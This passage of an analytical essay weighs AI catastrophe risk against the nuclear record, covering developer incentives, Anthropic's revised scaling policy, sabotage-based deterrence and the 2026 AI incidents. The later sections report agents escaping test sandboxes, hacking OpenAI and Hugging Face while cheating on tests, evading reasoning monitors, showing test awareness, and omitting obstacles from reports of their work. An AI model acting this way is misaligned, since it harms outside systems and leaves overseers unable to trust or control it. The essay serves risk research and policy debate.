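This correlation can reduce or increase the risk of catastrophe, depending on whether anyone can stop a misaligned system after deployment. If one misaligned system is enough to kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the shared test is much safer. Separate tests could be safer if aligned systems can contain a few misaligned ones, as Kraus suggests they might, because at least some developers would almost certainly have aligned systems.

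Correlation between developers doesn't prevent the risk from accumulating over time. If each new generation of AI brings an independent 5 per cent chance of a shared flaw, the chance of at least one failure over ten generations is again 40 per cent. The total would stay near 5 per cent only if the generations were correlated too, so that a test that worked for the first would also work for the rest.

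### How many developers count

In his interview, Soares names Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI as companies trying to build AI that is smarter than any human. Other developers of advanced models include Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and several other companies in China. There are roughly ten developers in total, about as many as there are nuclear states, though the number depends on how far behind the leaders a developer can be and still count.

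More people could deploy a dangerous system than could build one, just as more people have been able to fire nuclear weapons than to decide national policy. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough computing power can run or modify these models. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. If the same gap applied to dangerous capabilities, restraint by the leading closed developers would delay wider access by only about four months, unless open-model developers also held back.

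When thousands of people run the same model, the risks are not independent, because any flaws in the model are common to every copy. But people use the model differently and may remove its safeguards, so they can expose a flaw that the original developer would never have triggered.

Carlsmith expects the number of capable developers to keep growing unless someone actively tries to prevent it. If each developer had an independent 0.5 per cent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, going from ten developers to forty would raise the total risk from about 5 to 18 per cent a year. Kennedy's fear that there would be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975 did not come true, which is a reason not to take such growth for granted. But governments could limit the spread of the bomb by persuading other governments not to build it, whereas anyone can copy published model weights and nobody can reliably recall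 them.

### What the nuclear record shows about coordination

Some people who work on AI risk use the nuclear record as evidence about how humanity will handle AI. In a forum post, *How good is humanity at coordination?*, the AI safety researcher Buck (2020) describes two camps. One sees the near misses and the Soviet Dead Hand system as proof that people can't be trusted with dangerous technology, while the other sees the absence of nuclear use since 1945 as evidence that people handle it well. By Buck's account, the pessimists tend to put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 40 to 80 per cent and the optimists at 1 to 10 per cent.

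The post is mostly a dialogue between Buck, who leans towards the pessimists, and an imagined optimist. The optimist distrusts dramatic stories such as those in Ellsberg's book and prefers questions that people could have bet on in 1945, such as how many nuclear weapons anyone would fire in the next fifty years. Buck admits he would have lost that bet, but says he might have given non-use a 30 per cent chance, so the result would not have greatly surprised him. He thinks he would have won most bets on whether governments would behave recklessly. The optimist replies that writers such as Russell gave non-use a much lower chance at the time, and Buck concedes the point.

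Scoring these bets shows why the two camps can look at the same history and disagree. Suppose the optimist had given non-use a 90 per cent chance. Non-use would then favour the optimist by three to one. But Buck imagines giving a 30 per cent chance to various reckless acts that the optimist would have put at 5 per cent. Each one that happened would favour Buck by six to one, so a single one would outweigh the optimist's success. However, reckless acts are evidence about how governments behave, and the risk of catastrophe also depends on how often such behaviour leads to nuclear war, so governments may have been as reckless as Buck thinks and still have run a lower risk than he assumed.

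Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, takes roughly this view in the comments. He thinks the absence of really bad failures suggests that some "filter" makes them unlikely, even if nobody knows what it is. He says he might put the risk from AI at around 30 per cent if he believed instead that coordination was hard and the world had been lucky.

Other commenters objected to Shah's argument on the grounds of observation selection effects, since nobody would be left to observe a history in which everyone had died. He replied that a disaster killing a tenth of humanity was much more likely than one killing nearly everyone, and that no man-made disaster had killed even a tenth. Selection effects therefore do little to weaken his evidence. A greater difficulty is that whatever has prevented catastrophe so far may not apply to AI. If fear of retaliation prevented nuclear war, it would not stop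 an AI developer from misjudging a test. If people become more careful when the stakes are high, as the optimists suggest, that might also help with AI, but only if developers recognise the stakes.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who are pessimists about AI, also cite the Cold War as a crisis that humanity dealt with effectively, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). They use it to argue that governments could agree not to build superintelligence, whereas Buck's optimist uses it to argue that people can manage dangerous technology once they have it.

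Preventing anyone from building a technology is harder than preventing its use, and governments failed to do it with nuclear weapons. Nine states have them, including at least four that supporters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty wanted to stop from getting them. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity could not survive even one misaligned superintelligence, so in their view it would not be enough to stop most AI developers from deploying one. Defenders of the comparison answer that a small group of developers might all hold back if they agreed that alignment was very hard, just as no nuclear state has used its weapons since 1945. But a nuclear state can hold back and still keep its weapons, whereas an AI developer would have to leave a valuable system unused or never build it.

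## Weapons valued unused and AI systems valued in use

A nuclear missile is useful mainly as a deterrent, and it deters an attack as long as the enemy believes that someone might fire it. A government that never fires its missiles therefore still gets what it paid for. An AI developer spends its money on training a system and earns it back only by deploying it, either to customers or in the company's own research. In most years a nuclear state loses almost nothing by holding back, while a developer that holds back loses revenue and perhaps its lead over rivals. A company that expected to earn $26 billion a year from a new model, for example, would give up $500 million for each extra week of testing.

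The contrast is weaker in wartime. If nuclear weapons could have won the war in Vietnam, the United States gave up a great deal by choosing not to use them. But few governments have faced that choice, while an AI developer faces a similar one with every new system.

As a result, a typical year brings no nuclear use but many AI deployments. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, report that companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two. If all 53 were used and each counts as a trial without catastrophe, the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk per model is about 5.5 per cent. Even that loose bound applies only to systems like those of 2023, which could not have caused the catastrophe in question because they were too weak to take power from anyone. The nuclear record, by contrast, consists of weapons that could have caused a catastrophe but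 stayed unused.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, rewrote its safety policy because of the disadvantage of holding back when other developers did not. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of capability and the safeguards that each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

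Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead requires Anthropic to publish a plan for reducing risks and to produce regular risk reports, some of which outsiders review. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July.

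PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's reason. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research.

The argument that holding back a dangerous AI system is pointless once a rival has released one is stronger if both systems would fail for the same reasons. Suppose the rival's system has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If a second, equally dangerous system would fail independently, releasing it raises the total risk to almost 10 per cent, so holding it back still prevents nearly half the danger. If the two would fail together because of a shared flaw, holding the second one back prevents nothing. But every developer can make this argument about the others,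 and if they all act on it, none of them pauses. Nuclear states don't have this problem in peacetime, because they don't fall behind their rivals by not firing their weapons.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the policy change in advance. But he thinks the company broke promises that people had relied on, making it harder for developers and governments to trust one another. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, maintains that the specific commitments were a mistake and that goals to aim for work better. The dispute matters beyond Anthropic because a pledge to hold back can reassure rivals only if they expect the developer to keep it even when that becomes difficult.

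Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that nine months later Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* attributes to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the view that no single company can slow down without help from regulators. The pause is evidence against that view, but only partial evidence, because a company that pauses general release can still develop new models and use them internally.

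Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also rejects the picture of AI as a set of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train their systems, how well they can see what goes on inside them, and whether they are willing or required to hold one back. Nye made much the same objection to comparing nuclear war with coin flips. Neither objection shows that people will reduce the risk far enough, even though they can change it, and the risk from AI depends on the choices of the least careful developers as well as Anthropic's.

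### A danger to whoever deploys it

There is also an argument that fear of harming themselves should restrain AI developers more than it restrains nuclear states. A nuclear attack harms the attacker only if someone retaliates or the attack has other consequences, such as fallout or lost allies. A misaligned system capable of causing a catastrophe would harm its own developer directly.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (August 2019), Shah put the chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people at very roughly 90 per cent, even without extra efforts by those most concerned about the long-term future. Asked whether competition would push developers to build powerful systems despite safety failures, he said this seemed somewhat untrue. He thought the usual comparison with mutually assured destruction was wrong, because a nuclear threat works by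 hurting the other side, while an AI catastrophe would also hurt the side that caused it.

A commenter found this confusing. Both sides die in mutually assured destruction, so to the commenter the danger to one's own side seemed to make nuclear weapons and AI more alike. If governments had been reckless with nuclear weapons despite that danger, developers might be equally reckless with AI.

Shah replied that he had put his point badly. Firing a nuclear weapon does not in itself hurt the country that fires it, whereas deploying a dangerous AI system hurts whoever deploys it. He thought nuclear brinkmanship arose because a state with the weapon could destroy a rival that lacked it without being harmed itself. This gave each side a reason to race, which led to the threats of mutual destruction. If no developer can gain by deploying a misaligned system, developers lack that reason to race, and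 the Cold War is hardly any evidence about what they will do. He compared the commenter's inference to predicting rain because it rained yesterday, when yesterday was cloudy and today is sunny.

The commenter accepted much of this but concluded more narrowly that people may be safer than they think, provided no AI race begins. Shah agreed with that summary.

Shah's argument is sound for a system everyone knows is misaligned. But developers race because they hope to build a safe system, which could bring its owner huge profits or military power at a rival's expense. That hope can start a race even if nobody would want the dangerous version. Fear of disaster will deter developers only if it outweighs their hope of winning, which depends on how likely they think a disaster is.

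### When deployment pays

Suppose a developer gains G if a system is safe and loses L if it is not, and believes that the chance of danger is p. If holding back brings neither gain nor loss, deployment pays when

(1 − p)G > pL

which is the same as p < G / (G + L). If the loss is 100 times the gain, the developer should deploy only if it thinks the danger is below about 1 per cent. This is self-deterrence in its simplest form. No rival has to threaten anything, and a larger loss makes the developer more cautious.

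Competition changes the result because a developer may also lose by holding back. If holding back would let a rival win the race with a safe system, and the developer's loss from this would be M, deploying has the higher expected value when p < (G + M) / (G + L). The last column of the table assumes that M is 20 times G.

| Loss from a catastrophe, compared with the gain | Deploy if believed danger is below | The same, if losing the race costs 20 times the gain |
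|---|---|---|
| 30 times | 3% | 68% |
| 100 times | 1% | 21% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 2% |
| 1 million times | 0.0001% | 0.002% |

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect that states in a race might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of an AI. They contrast this with the standard of Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American bomb project. Before the first nuclear test, scientists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Compton reportedly would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. In the simple formula, that threshold corresponds to a loss about 330,000 times the gain. Fear of defeat raises the threshold, so that even if the gain is small, a state would accept a risk of about 10 per cent if it thought defeat was a tenth as bad as catastrophe. A government is more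 likely to make that judgement if it ignores most of the deaths a catastrophe would cause.

A developer that fears catastrophe far more than defeat can also drop out of the race. Suppose two teams have skipped so many precautions to keep pace with each other that each would have a 99 per cent chance of disaster. If one drops out and announces it, the other can slow down and perhaps finish with a 1 per cent risk. The team that dropped out loses the race but is much more likely to survive. This works only if that team trusts the winner to slow down and can accept what the winner does next.

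The formula uses the developer's estimate of the danger, which may be very different from the true danger. Suppose the loss is 100 times the gain, G, and the true danger is 10 per cent, but the developer concludes from its tests that the danger is 0.5 per cent. It deploys because it expects an average gain of about half of G, when it should expect an average loss of about nine times G. The developer could make this mistake even if the catastrophe would kill everyone in the company.

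An attacker who orders a nuclear strike knows roughly what the weapons will do to the target and is mainly uncertain about how others will respond. A developer may deploy an AI system without knowing that it is dangerous, especially if the system behaves well whenever it is tested. The scientists who worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere could calculate the answer from known physics, but no one can yet calculate whether an AI model is dangerous from the billions of numbers in it.

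In this respect, a mistaken deployment is closer to a launch on a false alarm than to a deliberate attack. But an officer who doubts an alarm usually has good reason to wait and nothing to gain from a launch if the alarm is false, while a developer who doubts a warning about its own system has a commercial reason to deploy it.

Shah's case for optimism therefore depends on developers discovering the danger in time. Shah, who now heads Google DeepMind's team for the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence, told Rob Wiblin in a podcast recorded in December 2025 that he expects people to see problems coming. He thinks researchers can already work on the main difficulties, such as overseeing systems more capable than people, but he sees some risk that methods that work on today's systems will fail once systems are powerful enough to take over. If he is right, p will rise with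 the danger and self-deterrence will work. Wiblin objected that success in aligning present systems is not strong evidence about superhuman ones.

### Which nuclear event deployment resembles

The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons usually matches deployment with use in war. Other nuclear activities have different records.

| Nuclear event | Record | What the actor gains | Who bears the immediate danger |
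|---|---|---|---|
| Use in war | None since August 1945 | Military advantage, often doubtful | The target |
| Building the bomb | Ten states, including South Africa | Security and status | Few people until someone uses it |
| Testing a weapon | More than 2,000 explosions | Knowledge and a show of strength | People exposed to fallout |
| Running a power reactor | Hundreds of reactors, several meltdowns | Electricity, every day | The operator and its neighbours |

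If deploying AI is like using nuclear weapons in war, the record is encouraging, because no nuclear state has used one in war for 81 years. If it is like building the bomb, most countries that could have built one did not, but ten did. Ten would be too many if, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, a single builder of superintelligence is enough to kill everyone. If it is like testing the bomb, the precedent is that governments tested repeatedly while they thought the tests useful and the harm tolerable.

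Using a nuclear weapon in war resembles deploying an AI system in how bad the outcome could be, but it is the worst match for the incentives to deploy. Building a bomb is a closer match, because governments expected to benefit from it and feared that rivals would build one first. But the ten bomb programmes show only that governments were willing to build bombs. They do not show how often a step taken under such incentives ends in catastrophe, because building a bomb kills hardly anyone by itself.

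A power reactor is the closest match to an AI system in several ways. It is valuable only while it runs, nobody wants an accident, and an accident harms its operator. Accidents still happened at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. After each one, operators and regulators tightened their rules, and most reactors kept running. AI developers could learn in the same way from accidents that leave people able to respond, but not from one that permanently takes that ability away. The reactor record supports the view that self-deterrence reduces accidents without eliminating them, which is less reassuring than 81 years without the use of nuclear weapons in war.

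### Published criticisms of the analogy

Klyman and Piliero think the differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter more than the similarities. They accept that both need scarce physical inputs, enriched uranium or plutonium for nuclear weapons and advanced chips for AI, and that the United States and China control more than two thirds of the world's computing power for AI. But a country can run nuclear power stations without making bomb-grade material, whereas the same AI model can help one person design a drug and another make a nerve agent. It is also easy to notice reactors and centrifuges being moved across a border, but not a model being copied.

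They conclude that governments should concentrate on how states behave rather than try to restrict access to the technology. One of their models is the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, because it restricted how captains used their ships, not which ships they had. A similar agreement could require states to give notice of dangerous AI incidents or large training runs. They also suggest that the United States share safety technology with China, as it shared the idea of coded locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. This fits the logic of self-deterrence, since each side gains if the other makes fewer mistakes.

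A critic writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, points to the alignment problem. Keeping nuclear weapons safe ultimately means controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties, but AI developers must also control a system that might outwit them. A bomb cannot deceive its inspectors, so even the worst Cold War accidents involved nothing like a misaligned system that hides its aims.

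*Today's AI Threat*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that comparisons with nuclear war encourage people to think of AI risk as all or nothing. It prefers a comparison with nuclear winter, the chain of uncertain effects on climate and food supplies that could follow a nuclear war, because AI can disrupt many global systems at once. If most of the harm comes this way, no single deployment is catastrophic, and self-deterrence is weak because a developer whose system adds a little to disinformation or distrust suffers only a small share of the damage.

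### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Since developers may not fear their own systems enough, Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on rivals to restrain them. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence must expect other states to sabotage the project. They describe responses that escalate from spying and covert interference in training to open cyberattacks on data centres and their power supplies, and finally to physical attacks.

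Hendrycks and colleagues expect this situation to arise by default. A rival's superintelligence would threaten other states whether or not the rival kept control of it, and data centres are expensive and hard to hide or protect. They recommend making the situation more stable, for example by telling rivals in advance what would provoke sabotage and by allowing checks on data centres.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a government that thinks its AI system is perfectly safe might still stop developing it because it expects an attack. The name resembles mutually assured destruction, but the comparison fits badly. Nuclear deterrence relies on threatening retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on threatening action before a rival finishes its work. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this difference and compare MAIM with American efforts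 to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation considers the difference dangerous. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that the nuclear peace held because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. He also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. With no clear point at which to attack, each side would watch the other with near paranoia. This resembles the reciprocal fear of surprise attack that worried Schelling.

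*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published by AI Frontiers, argues that deterrence is difficult because AI progress is hard to detect. In 1949 American and British weather aircraft caught radioactive particles from the first Soviet bomb test on paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe the result. The Modern War Institute's critic expects no equivalent evidence when someone first deploys a superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can deter without an exact threshold. They would threaten projects in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement. They expect such a project to take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to act.

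Other critics at RAND ask why the threat of sabotage would make a state stop racing. If sabotage only destroys the AI programme, a state loses about as much by giving the programme up voluntarily as by carrying on and getting caught. In the earlier calculation, the threat lowers the expected gain from racing but adds little to the loss. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the racing state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres and would risk further escalation. Both add to the loss, but this reply relies on the danger of a wider war.

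Protecting AI projects could also make matters worse. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if the projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes Yudkowsky's related 2023 proposal that countries which had agreed to halt advanced AI should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban. Any such scheme assumes that outsiders can detect dangerous progress and stop it in time.

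In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that it will then delay American work by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. His estimates also imply a 40 per cent chance that the United States does not back down after such sabotage, which makes the combined chance of serious sabotage without an American retreat about 17 per cent. Not all of those cases would lead to war, but a policy meant to prevent one catastrophe could add to the risk of another.

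MAIM also does little about a company that deploys a misaligned system by mistake without appearing to seek dominance. Rivals may see no reason to attack it, or may be running similar systems themselves.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and he favours investing in better intelligence and in defences against the harm AI could do. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), by his RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller, also favours resilience over sabotage. Both plans stay closer to the Cold War logic that a country able to survive an attack has less reason to strike first. But Frelinger and Mueller say their strategy does not aim to slow AI development, so it leaves the decision to deploy with developers who may misjudge their own systems.

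## Whether AI developers learn from incidents and form norms

Developers who misjudge their own systems might learn from their mistakes, as the nuclear powers did when they set up the hotline and ended airborne alert. They might also come to share a norm against taking some risks, however profitable. The nuclear powers took years to learn and decades to form a norm. AI developers had their first run of serious public failures in 2026, so there are only a few months of evidence on whether they will do either.

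### When a warning helps

Carlsmith calls it a "warning shot" when a fairly weak AI system seeks power in unintended ways and people catch and correct the problem. Such a system might lie to its developers, break out of a test environment or gain unauthorized access to resources. He would rather see these failures early, when systems are easier to control and researchers have more time to respond. He quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who expects gradual progress to give plenty of warning and hopes that people would stop building systems that kept failing in the same way.

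Carlsmith thinks it is too optimistic to rely on developers learning from incidents. They may notice a problem without being able to solve it, or correct only the behaviour they can see. If they penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies that people would detect. Something similar happened when the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast simulated organisms multiplied. His program measured each mutant's replication rate in a test environment and deleted the fast ones, but the organisms evolved to stop replicating during the test. When he made the test harder to recognise, they evolved to vary their behaviour at random, so some still got through.

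More capable systems can also better predict which behaviour people will catch, so warnings may become rarer even if the systems are no safer. Suppose a developer thinks a repair is 50 per cent likely to have worked, then tests the system for a month and sees no failures. If a remaining fault would have shown up in that time with 90 per cent probability, the chance that the repair worked rises to 91 per cent. If the system usually recognises tests, and a fault would have shown up with only 10 per cent probability, the chance rises to 53 per cent.

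There are already signs of this problem. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that its model GPT-6.2 Astra showed more awareness of being tested than GPT-6 Astra, the version released in September 2026. In some tests it was also better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning. Good test results from the newer model are therefore weaker evidence that it is safe.

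Even a clear warning may not stop everyone, and Carlsmith again cites climate change as an example. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse when he wrote in 2021.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security weaknesses. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, in an environment that should have had no internet access. Some of them escaped and broke into part of OpenAI's own research network and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a main cause was that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding answers online. No human had told them to attack anyone. OpenAI called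 the incident a "warning shot".

The company had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided not to stop the test. In early July the security team made repairs after an outage and restarted the tests, but the people leading that response did not understand the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. Sagan argued that organisations learn from errors only if people report them. Here some people knew about the errors, but that knowledge did not reach those who could have stopped the tests.

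OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of many models in training, a safeguard that might have worked here, but it did not use it in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it made that estimate with hindsight, after studying what the agents did.

Other developers had similar failures. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed hacking incidents that occurred during tests overseen by one contractor, the Israeli company Irregular Security. In some cases the models broke into outside websites and computer systems. Because these competitors relied on the same contractor, their risks were correlated. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in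 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of unauthorised access by its models.

What developers can learn from these incidents depends on what caused them. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blames human error in setting up the tests and says his company fixed it the same day. OpenAI concluded that its own July incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. It found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. Both explanations may be right, since they concern different incidents. Better containment is enough if poor containment was the only fault, but if training also produced the behaviour, a developer that only improves containment will have to keep improving it as its models get better at breaking out.

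### What the developers changed

| Response in 2026 | Failure it should block | Does it bind rivals? | Position by late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August training pause | Agents escape from a closed environment | No | Ended after two weeks |
| OpenAI's September training pause | The same | No | Ended on 1 October |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | A released model exceeds its permissions | No | GPT-6.2 Astra released on 17 November |
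| Outside evaluators inside companies | Staff miss or hide warning signs | No, but OpenAI promised to match Anthropic | Begun at Anthropic, agreed at OpenAI on narrower terms |
| White House accord | Weak or unchecked safeguards | Six companies, voluntarily | No common auditor |

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. During the two-week pause it isolated its research systems more strongly and extended its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring increases the computing power needed for the monitored work by an estimated 20 per cent. Staff who receive a serious alert must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

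These changes did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, about ten weeks after the Hugging Face breach, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access during training. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company detected this escape within minutes but let the training run continue for another two hours, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has yet tested the complaint, but a state suing OpenAI has little reason to exaggerate how quickly the company noticed. If the allegations are true, OpenAI had become much faster at noticing an escape but was still slow to stop one.

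OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, barred them from the internet and used teams of agents to look for ways out. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, so a more difficult route may still exist.

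Outsiders have only partly checked this work. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

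OpenAI showed restraint more directly when it cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came nearly two months later, days before Anthropic was due to list its shares. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was about as well aligned as GPT-6 Astra on most measures, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. The replacement was therefore not clearly safer than the model already on sale.

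### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

Most outside testing used to happen shortly before a model's release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the July incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for hidden misbehaviour, therefore wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Apollo has a stake in this proposal because it does this kind of work, but its point about timing is sound.

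In September Anthropic promised evaluators employee-level access to its models, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that by mid-October six METR employees had office space at Anthropic and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They can publish their findings without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

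OpenAI signed narrower agreements with Apollo, METR and two other organisations in November. Sydney Von Arx, who founded another AI safety group, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expected to deepen these relationships. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team is allowed to explain publicly the limits on its work. That right is valuable because readers can then tell whether a finding of no problems came from a full search or a restricted one. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi objects that none of the four will check whether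 OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

The White House accord covers more companies but requires less of them. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page document, which calls for internal safeguards, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator and oversight by a board committee. It specifically covers models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways, so the signatories were clearly responding to the summer's incidents. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that Trump described the approach as "self-policing".

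Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document names no common auditor or single testing method, although the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Those meetings could become something like the yearly reviews under the Incidents at Sea agreement. But that agreement bound both rivals whose ships were colliding, while no Chinese AI developer has signed the accord.

### Whether learning can keep up

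AI developers have responded faster than nuclear governments usually did. The United States and the Soviet Union took five years after the *Walker* collisions to agree on rules for their ships, while OpenAI changed its procedures within weeks. AI failures also happen often, and developers can rerun a test to see whether a fix works, which governments could not do with the Cuban missile crisis.

Developers may have learned from the earlier escapes even though more soon followed. Agents carry out far more tasks in a few weeks than the nuclear forces had crises in decades, so the number of escapes per task may have fallen. Outsiders cannot calculate that rate without knowing how many tasks the agents attempted. Companies also find old incidents when they look for them, and OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

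Organisations also have to learn from each other's incidents. In October, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff during a test involving another outside firm, Trajectory Labs. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three such events, none of which exposed private data. Irregular's failures were already public, but they had not led to safeguards that prevented these events.

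How much developers can learn from failures depends on what share of them are irreversible. Suppose developers need ten failures to learn how to prevent more. If one failure in 100 is irreversible, there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one of the ten will be. If one in five is irreversible, the chance is 89 per cent.

The share of failures that are irreversible seems low for 2026 systems. According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is right, and each case counts as a separate trial, 80 failures without an irreversible one give a 95 per cent upper bound of 3.7 per cent on the share. But the bound is weak evidence about later systems, which could be better both at hiding a fault and at resisting correction. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first failure of a superintelligence to leave no chance of recovery,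 so on their view even a hundred well-handled incidents with weaker systems would leave the main danger untested. The 2026 incidents are better evidence for Garfinkel's hope that people will get warnings than for his hope that they will stop building systems that keep failing.

### No taboo yet

A norm as strong as the nuclear taboo would stop developers from taking a dangerous step even when it was profitable and legal. Schelling thought the tradition of non-use held because the line between nuclear and conventional weapons is clear. AI has no equally clear line, because every developer deploys systems and outsiders cannot easily tell a reckless release from a careful one.

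One possible limit is on using AI to build more powerful AI without human involvement, which some researchers want governments to regulate. So far, developers have responded to progress toward this by taking precautions rather than stopping. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which is well short of full automation. OpenAI increased its monitoring and released the model.

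The evidence for weaker norms is better. Four developers have disclosed embarrassing incidents, although Hugging Face announced the July breach five days before OpenAI disclosed its part in it. California also alleges that OpenAI had made public only 27 of its more than 80 losses of control. Altman felt enough pressure to match Anthropic's promise of access for outside evaluators, and three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired criticised the company publicly for falling short of it. These norms resemble Paul's tradition of non-use, which rests on reputation, more than Tannenwald's taboo. The damage to OpenAI's reputation was not enough to make it grant the access Altman had promised.

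The nuclear norm also grew stronger with each year that nobody broke it, and AI developers have no unbroken record to build on. Frequent escapes could make the next one seem ordinary, though a serious accident that people survived might create the revulsion now missing. It is too early to conclude that no strong norm will form, since Dulles was still trying to remove the stigma from the bomb eight years after Hiroshima. But if a norm for AI took eight years to form, many generations of AI systems would be released before it could restrain them.
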